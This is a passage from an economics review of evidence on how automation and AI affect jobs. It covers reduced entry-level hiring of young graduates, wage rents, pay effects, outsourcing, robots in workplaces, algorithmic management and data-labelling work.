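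Many people also enter such programmes when their earnings are unusually low. A cook who normally earns 500 a week might earn 300 in the months before training because the restaurant has cut her hours. If she later returns to 500, her pay will have risen by two-thirds even if the training taught her nothing. Jacobs and Canedy therefore do not treat the pay gains as an effect of the programme, and they cite ten-year evaluations suggesting that its training did not improve outcomes. In Goldman's long-run study, displaced workers who took vocational or technical courses had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over ten years and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again, but they too had chosen to train. The randomised trials of sectoral programmes remain the stronger evidence that training can work.

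Some trained participants did reach primary jobs. About 5 per cent became registered nurses, and nearly as many became licensed practical nurses, a job that requires shorter training. The largest group, 16 per cent, drove heavy trucks. Truck driving counts as non-routine work, so a cashier who becomes a driver appears safer from automation, although self-driving vehicles may eventually threaten the new job. The score also doesn't measure exposure to AI. Someone who moves from an assembly line to a less routine office job scores well but may have become easier for AI to replace.

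Public programmes can direct people into secondary work. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate by the economist David Deming that about 40 per cent of participants end up in low-paid support jobs, such as nursing assistant, that are in high demand but offer little career growth. These placements get unemployed people back to work quickly and may well be an improvement for someone who has never had steady employment, but they would be a step down for a laid-off bookkeeper. Apprenticeships, in which people train while working for an employer, had the best results but made up only 2 per cent of the programme's training in 2023–24.

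## Entry-level hiring and the route into a career

A firm can reduce its junior staff without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people as existing juniors grow older, move up or leave. Suppose a company hires 25 graduates a year at the age of 22, and all of them stay. It then has 100 employees aged 22 to 25. If software takes over some of the junior work and the company cuts its yearly intake to 20, that number falls to 95 after one year and to 80 after four. During those four years, the company has as many employees over 25 as it would have had without the cut.

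A firm that cuts entry-level hiring pays no severance and keeps the staff who already know its customers and systems. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) cites evidence that firms may cut hiring before they lay off existing workers. The people a firm would otherwise have hired lose out, and most of them never learn which job they missed.

### Young workers in payroll records

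The best-known evidence that this is happening comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP. The August 2026 update follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by AI exposure and divides them into fifths.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young people who worked in the exposed occupations at the start, 89 did at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment there had grown as fast as in the other occupations. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent. Among workers aged 35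 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

The 19 per cent figure overstates job losses because it measures a gap between two groups that people can move between. If each group had 100 young people and 5 took less exposed jobs instead of exposed ones, the groups would number 95 and 105. The gap would be almost 10 per cent, although only 5 per cent of those in exposed jobs had moved. Total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the sample fell by 2 per cent. Less exposed jobs include skilled trades as well as cleaning, so they are not necessarily secondary jobs.

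Reduced hiring accounts for the gap. Since 2022, people of all ages have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and among the young this was at least as true in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. The rate at which firms hired young people, however, fell further in the exposed occupations. Those who did get in were not noticeably worse paid, as starting salaries for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. (The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs.)

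Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, to study how people use AI. Some users hand a task over to Claude, while others use it to help them do the task themselves. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank with age and was negligible for workers over 40. In occupations where people mostly used Claude as a helper, young people's employment did not decline in the same way.

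A possible reason is that juniors mostly contribute codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught in a classroom, and AI systems have absorbed a lot of it. Experienced workers rely more on tacit knowledge, which they pick up on the job. Employment of young people grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge. But those occupations largely require a degree, and the link was no longer statistically significant once Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for that.

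### Hires in government records

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, so its records may not represent the whole economy. The Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker avoids this problem in *You're (not) Hired* (2026) by using government records that match employees to employers. Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state, such as software publishing in Texas, by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by a statistically adjusted 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries.

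As in the payroll records, the main cause was a drop in hiring. Compared with older workers in the same industries, young people suddenly gained fewer new jobs, and employers also hired fewer of them to replace people who had left. Comparing workers within industries is useful because a slump in software sales, for instance, should affect applicants of all ages.

By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because there were fewer workers to divide by. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 40 a year, its rate is 40 per cent. Once it has shrunk to 88 young workers, hiring 35 a year gives the same rate. The industry has stopped shrinking, but it hires five fewer young people a year than it did before.

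Tucker's data measure exposure by industry rather than occupation, so a receptionist at a software company counts as exposed and a programmer at a hospital may not. This misclassification could make the effect look smaller or larger than it is.

### Graduates in shops and restaurants

Payroll records show that firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, but not where those young people went instead. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, followed graduates by linking their degree records to earnings records, which cover them wherever they work. They measured each college major's exposure by the jobs its graduates typically took before ChatGPT, and sorted the majors into ten groups. The most exposed majors include computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering, and the least exposed include nursing and education.

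In the most exposed tenth of majors, the share of graduates with a job just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, according to the Census Bureau's summary of *Graduating into Disruption*. The researchers attribute about half of the earnings loss to lower earnings within the sectors that hire these graduates, and the rest to a shift towards lower-paid sectors such as restaurants and retail (quoted in Palmer, 2026, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*).

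An invented class of 100 graduates shows how the two halves add up:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates in technical and professional firms | 90 | 78 |
| Their average weekly pay | 1,000 | 920 |
| Graduates in shops and restaurants | 10 | 22 |
| Their average weekly pay | 500 | 500 |
| Average weekly pay of the class | 950 | 828 |

In this example, twelve graduates, roughly one in eight, have moved from firms that used to pay 1,000 a week to lower-paid sector firms that pay 500, which cuts total weekly pay by 6,000. The 78 who still get into technical and professional firms earn 80 less each, which cuts it by another 6,240. Together, these losses average about 122 per graduate, or 13 per cent. If the pay gap between the sectors were smaller, more graduates would have to move to produce the same loss.

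Graduates who go into retail may well be in secondary jobs, but not all of them are, since someone who designs a supermarket chain's website also counts as a retail worker. Gioino describes computer science graduates ringing up groceries or bussing tables. This probably happened to some of them, but data on sectors can't show how many.

Lower earnings within sectors are harder to explain, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no change in starting salaries. Both results could be right if graduates still join technology firms but in lower-paid jobs, for example on the support desk instead of the programming team. Pay for each job would then stay the same while graduates' average pay fell. Smaller bonuses could also reduce earnings without changing starting salaries.

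The gap narrows as graduates gain experience, but it had not closed by the end of the researchers' data. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, quotes the researchers' explanation that some graduates took poor first jobs and later moved to better ones. People who graduated after ChatGPT's release did change jobs more often than earlier classes.

Among Americans who graduated from college between 1974 and 2011, those who did so during a large recession earned roughly 10 per cent less in their first year, but most of this loss faded within seven years. They recovered partly because employers began hiring again. If AI has permanently reduced the number of junior posts, recent graduates have less reason to expect a similar recovery. The Burning Glass and Strada figures also suggest that graduates whose first jobs don't require a degree often remain in such jobs.

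Even after these losses, computer-related degrees still lead to higher pay than most other degrees (McClure, 2026, *Graduation Disruption*). The average computer science graduate has therefore lost part of a large advantage, but that average could include a minority who never got into the profession.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

All three studies compare the years before and after ChatGPT's release. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that exposed jobs began to deteriorate too early for AI to be the main cause. They used unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely people in each of 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits. People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk than, for example, construction workers. This advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before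 ChatGPT's release, and the risk in exposed occupations then levelled off instead of rising further.

That finding concerns people who had already had a job, since most new graduates cannot claim unemployment insurance. It counts against a wave of layoffs caused by AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find either, but it has little bearing on hiring. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than 10 million profiles from LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The classes from 2021 onwards went into exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. This directly challenges the studies of young workers. Hill also notes that earnings for the most exposed majors had begun to weaken before ChatGPT's release.

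Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends began earlier, but explain the first part of the decline as a return to normal after the pandemic. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic because people could do much of the work at home. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth before peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 came later and took exposed occupations well below their 2018–19 position.

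An early start is good evidence that something other than AI set off the decline, but it does not explain why the decline continued for more than three years after the boom had unwound. That objection depends on treating 2018–19 as normal, and those years may also have been unusually good for exposed occupations.

Tucker's results raise the opposite difficulty, because hiring dropped almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when few firms can have reorganised any work around it. Employers might have held back because of what they expected AI to be able to do soon. Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that makes this less likely. Employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities came to believe that it could automate more office work, but they did not change their hiring plans. What they told researchers may differ from what employers did in late 2022.

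Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, question whether young people are a special case. According to The Economist, they found that job advertisements in exposed occupations fell as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and that the decline began before ChatGPT was released. This seems to contradict the payroll records, in which only young workers fell behind.

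But an equal fall in advertisements for senior and junior posts can hurt young workers more. If a firm stops advertising both, its senior staff can keep their jobs, while people looking for junior posts can't get in. Employment then drops only among the young, even if the employer isn't singling them out. On this view, any general hiring freeze in these occupations could be the cause, with or without AI.

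Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested a related explanation, that a general hiring freeze caused the gap. Such a freeze would hit 22–25-year-olds in exposed jobs hardest, because those jobs often require a degree and so people enter them at 22 or later, whereas many workers in less exposed jobs started before that age. If this fully explained the gap, it should disappear among jobs that people can enter straight from school. But they found a similar gap in occupations with few graduates, and among 18–21-year-olds, though the numbers for that age group are smaller and more erratic.

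### Interest rates, remote work and education

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Frank and colleagues found that exposed occupations' loss of advantage closely tracked the interest rate. Once they accounted for the rate, the period after ChatGPT's release added almost nothing to their explanation of unemployment risk, although the release appeared to have a large effect when they left the rate out.

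Other economists blame remote work, which makes it harder to train or supervise beginners. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring was much weaker once they accounted for remote work. A third possibility is that the pandemic disrupted education, leaving recent graduates less prepared for jobs that depend on what they learned in college.

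Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked all three by comparing occupations that were alike in each respect. These are their estimates of how much less employment of 22–25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, for firms with records since 2018:

| Occupations compared only if similar in | Difference, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (simple comparison) | −18 | 4 |
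| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | 4 |
| Amount of remote work | −15 | 5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | 5 |
| All of these | −8 | 6 |

Interest rates make no difference here, largely because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies. But the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall. Tucker tested the same explanation with a different method and concluded that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025, but not for how abruptly hiring dropped.

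On remote work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could with payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They attributed the disagreement to the different data sets. They also found a gap among occupations that people cannot do from home.

Education is the most serious challenge. Adjusting for it halves the estimate, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that adjusting for education may remove part of the effect they want to measure, because AI is best at replacing the knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the unadjusted estimate is closer to the truth, but the smaller one is closer if educated workers were struggling for other reasons. The payroll data do not show which explanation is right, and the researchers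 describe their results as early indicators, without claiming that AI caused them.

How people use AI supports their interpretation, because there is no obvious reason why interest rates or remote work would most harm young people in occupations where users hand whole tasks to AI. Young people's employment in exposed occupations also fell most steeply, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people used Claude most. However, these states may have had more technology companies that overhired during the pandemic.

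### What national surveys of graduates show

If AI had seriously damaged graduates' prospects, we might expect to see it in national figures. Underemployment among recent graduates is 42 per cent, still close to its usual rate. However, Gioino reports that their unemployment rate was 5.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, above the national rate. In its wage figures, the New York Fed (2026) defines recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with only a bachelor's degree.

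*Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute, an American research organisation, reports that 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations with strong recent growth. Unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, even though those without are much less exposed to AI. The institute concludes that AI probably did not cause the weaker job market.

National averages like these are weak evidence against the findings of Orr and colleagues, because the largest losses they report are confined to a tenth of majors. Suppose these majors account for a tenth of all graduates, and 12 in 100 of those graduates move into jobs that need no degree, as in the invented class. Underemployment among all new graduates would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. The average for people aged 22 to 27 would rise by less, because it includes some who graduated before ChatGPT.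 An occupation can also grow while its employers hire fewer beginners.

Another American research group, the Economic Innovation Group, found no sign that young graduates were working in occupations outside their field. Its paper *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* suggests that exposed occupations may be changing in ways that still leave plenty of work for newcomers. The finding on graduates' occupations conflicts more directly with the shift towards restaurants and retail, though a national average could again hide a change in a few majors. Graduates can also change sector without leaving their field, as an accountant does by joining a restaurant chain.

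The group also saw no sign of students avoiding exposed degrees. That has since changed in at least one subject. Gioino reports that computer science enrolment was 8.4 per cent lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. If fewer people train as programmers, those who do will have less competition for junior posts.

Employ America's undated analysis *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* objects that the most exposed majors have not consistently had the worst job market. The newer Census data partly rebut this. In McClure's plot of them, every major well above average exposure lost employment between 2022 and 2024, but so did some less exposed majors, so exposure is clearly not the only influence.

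Fairlie and Wu have the most recent figures. They examined unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work and AI was much more widely used than in 2023. Unemployment followed the normal summer pattern and did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points, but this broader rate was also not significantly higher than in earlier summers. They found some link between unemployment in 2026 and remote work.

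The results weigh against a general shortage of jobs for graduates, but they don't show whether those jobs have become worse, because a graduate who waits tables still counts as employed.

National survey data only partly match the payroll study. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment growth differed by 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations in the payroll records. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2 points and might have been zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the 2024 survey may explain part of this, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the whole economy.

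They also raise the possibility that young people who could not get jobs at ADP's clients found similar ones at firms outside the sample, which are often smaller. If so, the harm would be less than the payroll figures suggest, unless it matters which firm a person starts at.

### Paying for training with simple work

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models people who live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices learn by working beside an expert, and in the next period they are as skilled as their mentor was. Because a better mentor means higher pay later, novices accept lower wages to work for the best experts.

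Suppose a trainee at a law firm does simple work worth 500 a week, and teaching her takes 300 worth of a partner's time. The firm can pay her 200 and break even. Then AI becomes able to do the same work for 100. The trainee's work is now worth only 100 to the firm, so it would break even only if she paid 200 a week to be there. That might still be a good deal for her if the training raised her later pay by 400 a week for decades.

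In Ide's model, a new worker cannot pay a firm to train her, because she has no savings and wages cannot go below zero. She cannot borrow the money either, because a lender cannot repossess her skills. She can offer only her labour in exchange for training, and automation has made that labour less valuable. In reality, some families could afford to pay, which would leave the best training places to their children, but minimum-wage laws would stop most firms from offering such terms.

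Automation can reduce learning in the model even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. For example, there might be eight novices and four experts with skill levels of 100, 60, 40 and 20. If each expert needs four novices to do the simple work, the two best experts hire all eight and the other two cannot produce anything. Four novices reach a skill level of 100 and four reach 60, an average of 80. If a machine takes over half of the simple work, each expert needs only two novices, so all four experts can produce and output rises at once. All eight novices still have jobs, but only two learn from the best expert, and the average skill of the eight in the next period is 55 instead of 80.

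Over many generations, this slower spread of skill can reduce economic growth, and the losses of later generations can outweigh the early gain. But if AI saves the best experts a lot of time and they take on more projects as a result, they may train more novices than before. New kinds of work that need junior staff also help. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the harmful case better, but bases this mainly on studies of employment, plus reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

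If the juniors missing from the payroll records went there, they have professional work and may have decent pay, but a worse mentor. They are not in secondary jobs. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens. Ide recommends tracking which firms and mentors young workers go to, as well as how many find jobs.

### Promotion after entry

Direct evidence on whether AI has changed promotion inside firms is hard to find. The payroll and Census studies deal with hiring, employment and pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in the more exposed jobs. The slowdown, which was not specific to the young, could mean fewer promotions or smaller rises.

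Promotion rates can be misleading because they can rise when a firm cuts entry-level jobs. If a firm has 100 juniors and fills ten senior vacancies a year from among them, a junior has a 10 per cent chance of promotion each year. If it cuts the number of juniors to 80 and still has ten vacancies, the chance rises to 12.5 per cent. The remaining juniors have better prospects, but fewer people can get a junior job. The firm may later have too few experienced juniors to choose from, and so recruit senior staff from outside.

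People also build careers by moving between occupations and employers. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, used online résumés to show that young workers quickly move to better-paid and less routine occupations during their first ten years. A financial analyst, for example, may become a financial manager. Exposure to automation in a first job is therefore a weak predictor of exposure later on, but people may learn in their first job what the later one requires.

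In Gaur's model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career path. If fewer people work as analysts, fewer acquire the skills to become managers, so firms have more reason to automate management too. Young people can start in other occupations instead, which reduces the effect on relative wages in the long run. This helps future school leavers more than it helps recent graduates in exposed subjects.

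## Pay, contracts and control in automated workplaces

A primary job can become a secondary one while the same person holds it. For example, an insurer might buy software that checks most claims and keep a clerk to handle the ones it cannot settle. Her pay may stop rising, because more people could now do what is left of the job. The insurer may move her team to a contractor with worse terms, or use the software to set her targets and time her breaks. Her job could also improve if the software takes over the tedious claims and leaves her the interesting ones.

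### Why firms automate well-paid jobs first

An employer deciding whether to buy a machine compares its cost with the wage it would save, and that wage includes any wage rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add this to their earlier model of tasks. They write the pay for a job as:

wage = w × μ

Here w is the wage that workers of a given kind earn in jobs that pay no rent, and μ is the ratio of this job's wage to w. The premium over w, or rent, may come from a union agreement, a licensing rule, custom, or the employer's need to motivate staff it cannot easily supervise. Higher pay for rare skills or unpleasant conditions does not count as a rent.

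Suppose two equally able clerks could each earn 500 a week in a job without a rent. One has such a job. The other works for a unionised insurer that pays 750, so μ, the ratio of the second wage to the first, is 1.5.

| | Job with a wage rent | Job without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly wage | 750 | 500 |
| What the clerk could earn elsewhere | 500 | 500 |
| Employer's gain if the software costs 600 | 150 | −100 |
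| Employer's gain if the software costs 400 | 350 | 100 |

If the software costs 600 a week, only the insurer buys it. The insurer gains 150 and its clerk loses 250, so the economy is 100 worse off. That loss is the difference between the 600 spent on the software and the 500 worth of work the clerk now produces elsewhere. If the software costs 400, both employers buy it, and each purchase leaves the economy 100 better off.

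Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. Within groups of similar workers, automation lowered pay most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where workers were likely to be earning a premium. They then measured these premiums, or rents, more directly in three ways: how much an industry or occupation paid beyond what its workers' characteristics would predict, how far people's pay fell after they lost a job there, and how rarely people quit. The workforce as a whole had shifted from high-rent to low-rent jobs, and the groups most exposed to automation had shifted furthest.

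On average, automation pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than they could earn elsewhere. Someone who could earn 500 elsewhere would have been paid 675, so losing the job meant a pay cut of about 26 per cent. The loss of this premium explains about a fifth of the exposed groups' decline in relative pay. The rest came from lower demand for their work, which would have reduced their pay even if no job had paid a premium.

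Cost savings from automation raised productivity by about 3 per cent over the 36 years, but Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that 60 to 90 per cent of this gain was lost because firms automated jobs that were expensive only because of rents, leaving a net gain of 0.3 to 1.3 per cent.

This is good evidence for the premise that automation removes primary jobs, since pay above the alternatives and few resignations are two of their usual signs. Bosquet and colleagues found that routine jobs had paid less-educated workers hardly more than manual ones, but both results can be right if firms automated the routine jobs with the largest premiums. Bosquet and colleagues compared the average pay of the two kinds of job, while the 35 per cent refers only to the jobs that firms automated.

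The measures of rent are imperfect because they can pick up pay differences that are not rents in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense. An industry may pay more because it attracts workers who are more able in ways that surveys do not record, and a long-serving worker may lose pay after a layoff because her knowledge of her old employer is of no use to a new one. Resignation rates are less open to these objections, but people also quit less as they get older.

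In the model, each job's premium is fixed, so a firm can avoid paying it only by replacing the worker. A real employer can also use the threat of automation to negotiate lower pay. The insurer's clerks might agree to work for 600 if software could replace them for the same amount. They would keep their jobs but lose 150 of their 250 premium, and this loss would not appear in a survey of displaced workers. The lower pay of German machine operators who stayed with their employers after robots arrived may partly result from such bargains.

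According to the World Bank's *How New Technologies Are Reshaping Work in East Asia and Pacific* (2025), new technologies are often worth buying only in higher-wage sectors and richer economies. In many East Asian economies, jobs and wages grew in the sectors that adopted them, although workers did not share equally in the gains. Automation can therefore start with better-paid jobs and still raise pay for the workers who remain, if sales grow enough.

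### Pay in jobs exposed to AI

The largest estimate of AI's effect on pay comes from the investment firm Apollo. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to identify occupations with high AI use. They then compared wages in those occupations and the rest before and after 2023, using data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They report a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth in the high-use occupations and no detectable change in employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 per cent for service workers, with no significant effect for top earners.

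By "a decline in wage growth" of 6.7 per cent, Edlich and Slok seem to mean that pay ended up 6.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. They put the total loss at 28 billion dollars a year among 5.8 million workers, or about 4,800 dollars each, which is 6.7 per cent of a salary of 72,000 dollars. If the growth rate itself had fallen by 6.7 per cent, wages that had been growing by 3 per cent a year would still have grown by 2.8 per cent, a difference few workers would notice.

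The figure for service workers is hard to believe. People whose pay falls a quarter behind that of similar workers usually look for other jobs, yet employment did not fall. Few service occupations use chatbots much, so the estimate probably depends on a small number of them. Pay in low-paid jobs also rose unusually fast after the pandemic and then slowed, so the comparison is misleading if the exposed low-paid occupations had gained more than others during the rise.

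Edlich and Slok mention another problem with usage records, which tend to assign conversations to generic activities such as editing and programming. An occupation's average pay can also fall without anyone taking a pay cut if lower-paid recruits replace experienced staff.

Academic studies that follow individual workers have found much smaller effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their earnings and hours. It compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, and ruled out average effects on pay larger than about 2 per cent. Users reported saving around 3 per cent of their working time, so there was little extra output to share. Danish unions may also have protected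 wages, and the systems available in 2023 and 2024 could do far less than today's.

The slightly slower growth in base pay that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in exposed American jobs also points to a modest effect.

European evidence suggests that the losses fall mainly on high-skilled and medium-skilled workers, whereas Edlich and Slok find them among workers at the bottom. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) cites research on European regions by Minniti and colleagues, who found that each doubling of AI innovation in a region was associated with a fall of 0.6 to 1.6 per cent in the share of income that goes to workers. If workers start with 52 per cent of income, a 1 per cent fall would leave them with about 51.5 per cent. For high-skilled and medium-skilled workers, the loss came mainly through lower wages.

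The two studies measure different things, since a region may develop a lot of AI without its shops and offices using much of it. Workers' share of income can also fall while their pay rises, if profits rise faster. For now, the claim that AI has cut the pay of the lowest earners depends heavily on Apollo's estimates, and the studies of individual workers do not show a large loss for anyone. None of these studies can yet detect a slow decline, such as pay in an exposed occupation falling behind by half a per cent a year for two decades.

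### Temporary and outsourced work

Automation could encourage employers to keep a job but stop offering it on a permanent contract. Software that guides workers through each step shortens training, so a firm loses less when someone leaves and has less reason to offer permanent work. Software that divides work into units a client can count makes it easier to buy that work from a contractor. A firm that expects to automate a post within two years may also avoid filling it permanently.

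Firms have other reasons for outsourcing, however. In *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* (2017), Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder used German social security records to follow food, cleaning, security and logistics jobs that large employers had transferred to contractors. Wages in these jobs fell by about 10 to 15 per cent relative to similar jobs that stayed in-house.

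Goldschmidt and Schmieder concluded that outsourced workers lost a wage premium their old employer had paid. Outsourcing of cleaning, security and logistics accounted for around 9 per cent of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s. Machines did not take over these tasks. The firms saved money by moving low-paid staff out of companies where pay was generally high.

Workers can therefore lose rents without any automation. If the American industries that bought the most machinery also outsourced the most cleaning and catering, some of the lost rents that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to automation may be due to outsourcing. Technology can also make outsourcing easier, for example when scheduling software lets a contractor run cleaning teams at fifty sites from one office.

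A cleaner test compares employers under the same law with different amounts of technology. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, makes this comparison for Japanese nursing homes, which use robots to lift residents, help them move about and monitor them at night. Local governments subsidised the robots to different degrees, so some homes had more reason to buy them than others, whatever their staffing needs.

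Robots increased employment in the nursing homes, and the additional care workers and nurses had flexible contracts. The homes also found it easier to keep their staff. Hiring of this kind raises the share of less secure jobs even when no regular worker loses anything. For example, if a home with 40 regular and 20 non-regular workers hires another 6 non-regular workers, the non-regular share rises from 33 to 39 per cent.

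Monthly pay fell for regular nurses, which Eggleston and colleagues think reflects a lighter burden of care. If monitoring robots reduced the number of night shifts, for instance, a nurse would lose the night allowance but might well prefer the new schedule. Japan is also severely short of care staff, so employers there have a strong incentive to make the work bearable. A home with plenty of applicants might have used the same robots to cut jobs.

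In German factories, by contrast, workers in industries that used robots became more likely to stay with their employer. Similar technology therefore accompanied more stable jobs in Germany and more flexible contracts in the other setting. The machines did different work in the two places, but labour law, unions and the supply of workers probably mattered at least as much.

### Working alongside robots

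*Does Robotization Affect Job Quality?*, by José-Ignacio Antón, Enrique Fernández-Macías and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer, provides the main European evidence on robots and working conditions. It combines figures on industrial robots with surveys of workers from 1995 to 2005. Industries may buy robots because the work is already unpleasant, so the researchers predicted each industry's robot use from that of the same industry in other rich countries.

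Robots made work more intense, which in such surveys typically means working at high speed or to tight deadlines. They had no relevant effect on the physical environment or on how much skill and discretion people used. The result for intensity is plausible because a worker who feeds parts to a robot has to keep up with it. The lack of effect on discretion is evidence against the idea that robots generally take the interest out of jobs, at least in factories where much of the work was already repetitive.

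Robots have made work safer in some respects. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (2022), by Rania Gihleb, Osea Giuntella, Luca Stella and Tianyi Wang, found fewer injuries in parts of the United States with more robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure reduced annual injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers. German workers whose industries acquired robots did less physically demanding work and were less likely to report a disability. The American areas with more robots also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol, perhaps because of job losses, but the German workers showed no clear change in mental health or job satisfaction.

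Robots can also replace one kind of injury with another. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots and found that severe injuries were about 40 per cent lower in the robotic ones, but less serious injuries were about 77 per cent higher. Robots that bring shelves to workers spare them walking and some serious accidents. But a worker who stands in one place and picks items faster repeats the same movements all day, which can strain wrists and shoulders. The company sets the pace, and a slower one might keep the safety gain without the added strain.

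None of these changes alone turns a primary job into a secondary one, or the reverse. A well-paid factory job with a promotion ladder is still primary if the work speeds up. Robots can make a warehouse job safer, but the job is still secondary if most people leave it within a year.

### Software as supervisor

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, monitoring work, rating performance or deciding who keeps working. It started on delivery and taxi apps and is now common in ordinary firms. In *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, a 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, 90 per cent of American managers said their firm used at least one such tool. The share averaged 79 per cent across the four European countries and was 40 per cent in Japan.

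These figures cover tools ranging from shift-planning programs to software that scores employees and recommends dismissals, so they show how widely the tools are used but not how tightly they control workers. Most managers said the tools had improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one concern. Most often, managers said that accountability was unclear, that they could not follow the software's logic, or that it did not protect workers' health enough.

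Workers' representatives are more critical. At an ILO event in March 2026, trade unionists said that algorithmic management was already increasing the pace of work, digital surveillance and biased decisions (UN News, 2026). Neither side's account measures the effect on jobs. Unions hear mostly from members with complaints, and managers may not know what the software is like for the people it directs.

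In theory, closer monitoring should reduce the premium that employers pay to motivate staff, so pay could fall in a job supervised by software even if the work is no harder. Software may also undermine the fair procedures that Piore considered typical of primary jobs. It has no temper or favourites, as a bad supervisor might, but a worker has no one to dispute the decision with if software cuts her hours and nobody can explain why.

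Software that advises workers seems to have better effects than software used to police them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents with the assistant worked faster, their customers were politer and asked for a manager less often, and newer agents were less likely to quit. The firm could instead have used its records of these chats to rank agents and dismiss the slowest.

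### Data labelling and other work behind AI

AI also creates jobs, many of them insecure. Data workers label images, write examples for chatbots to copy, rate chatbots' answers and remove harmful material. AI companies buy this work from contractors, who may subcontract it, and rarely employ the workers directly.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity, describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. The median respondent earned 15 dollars an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or 22,620 dollars a year. Only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

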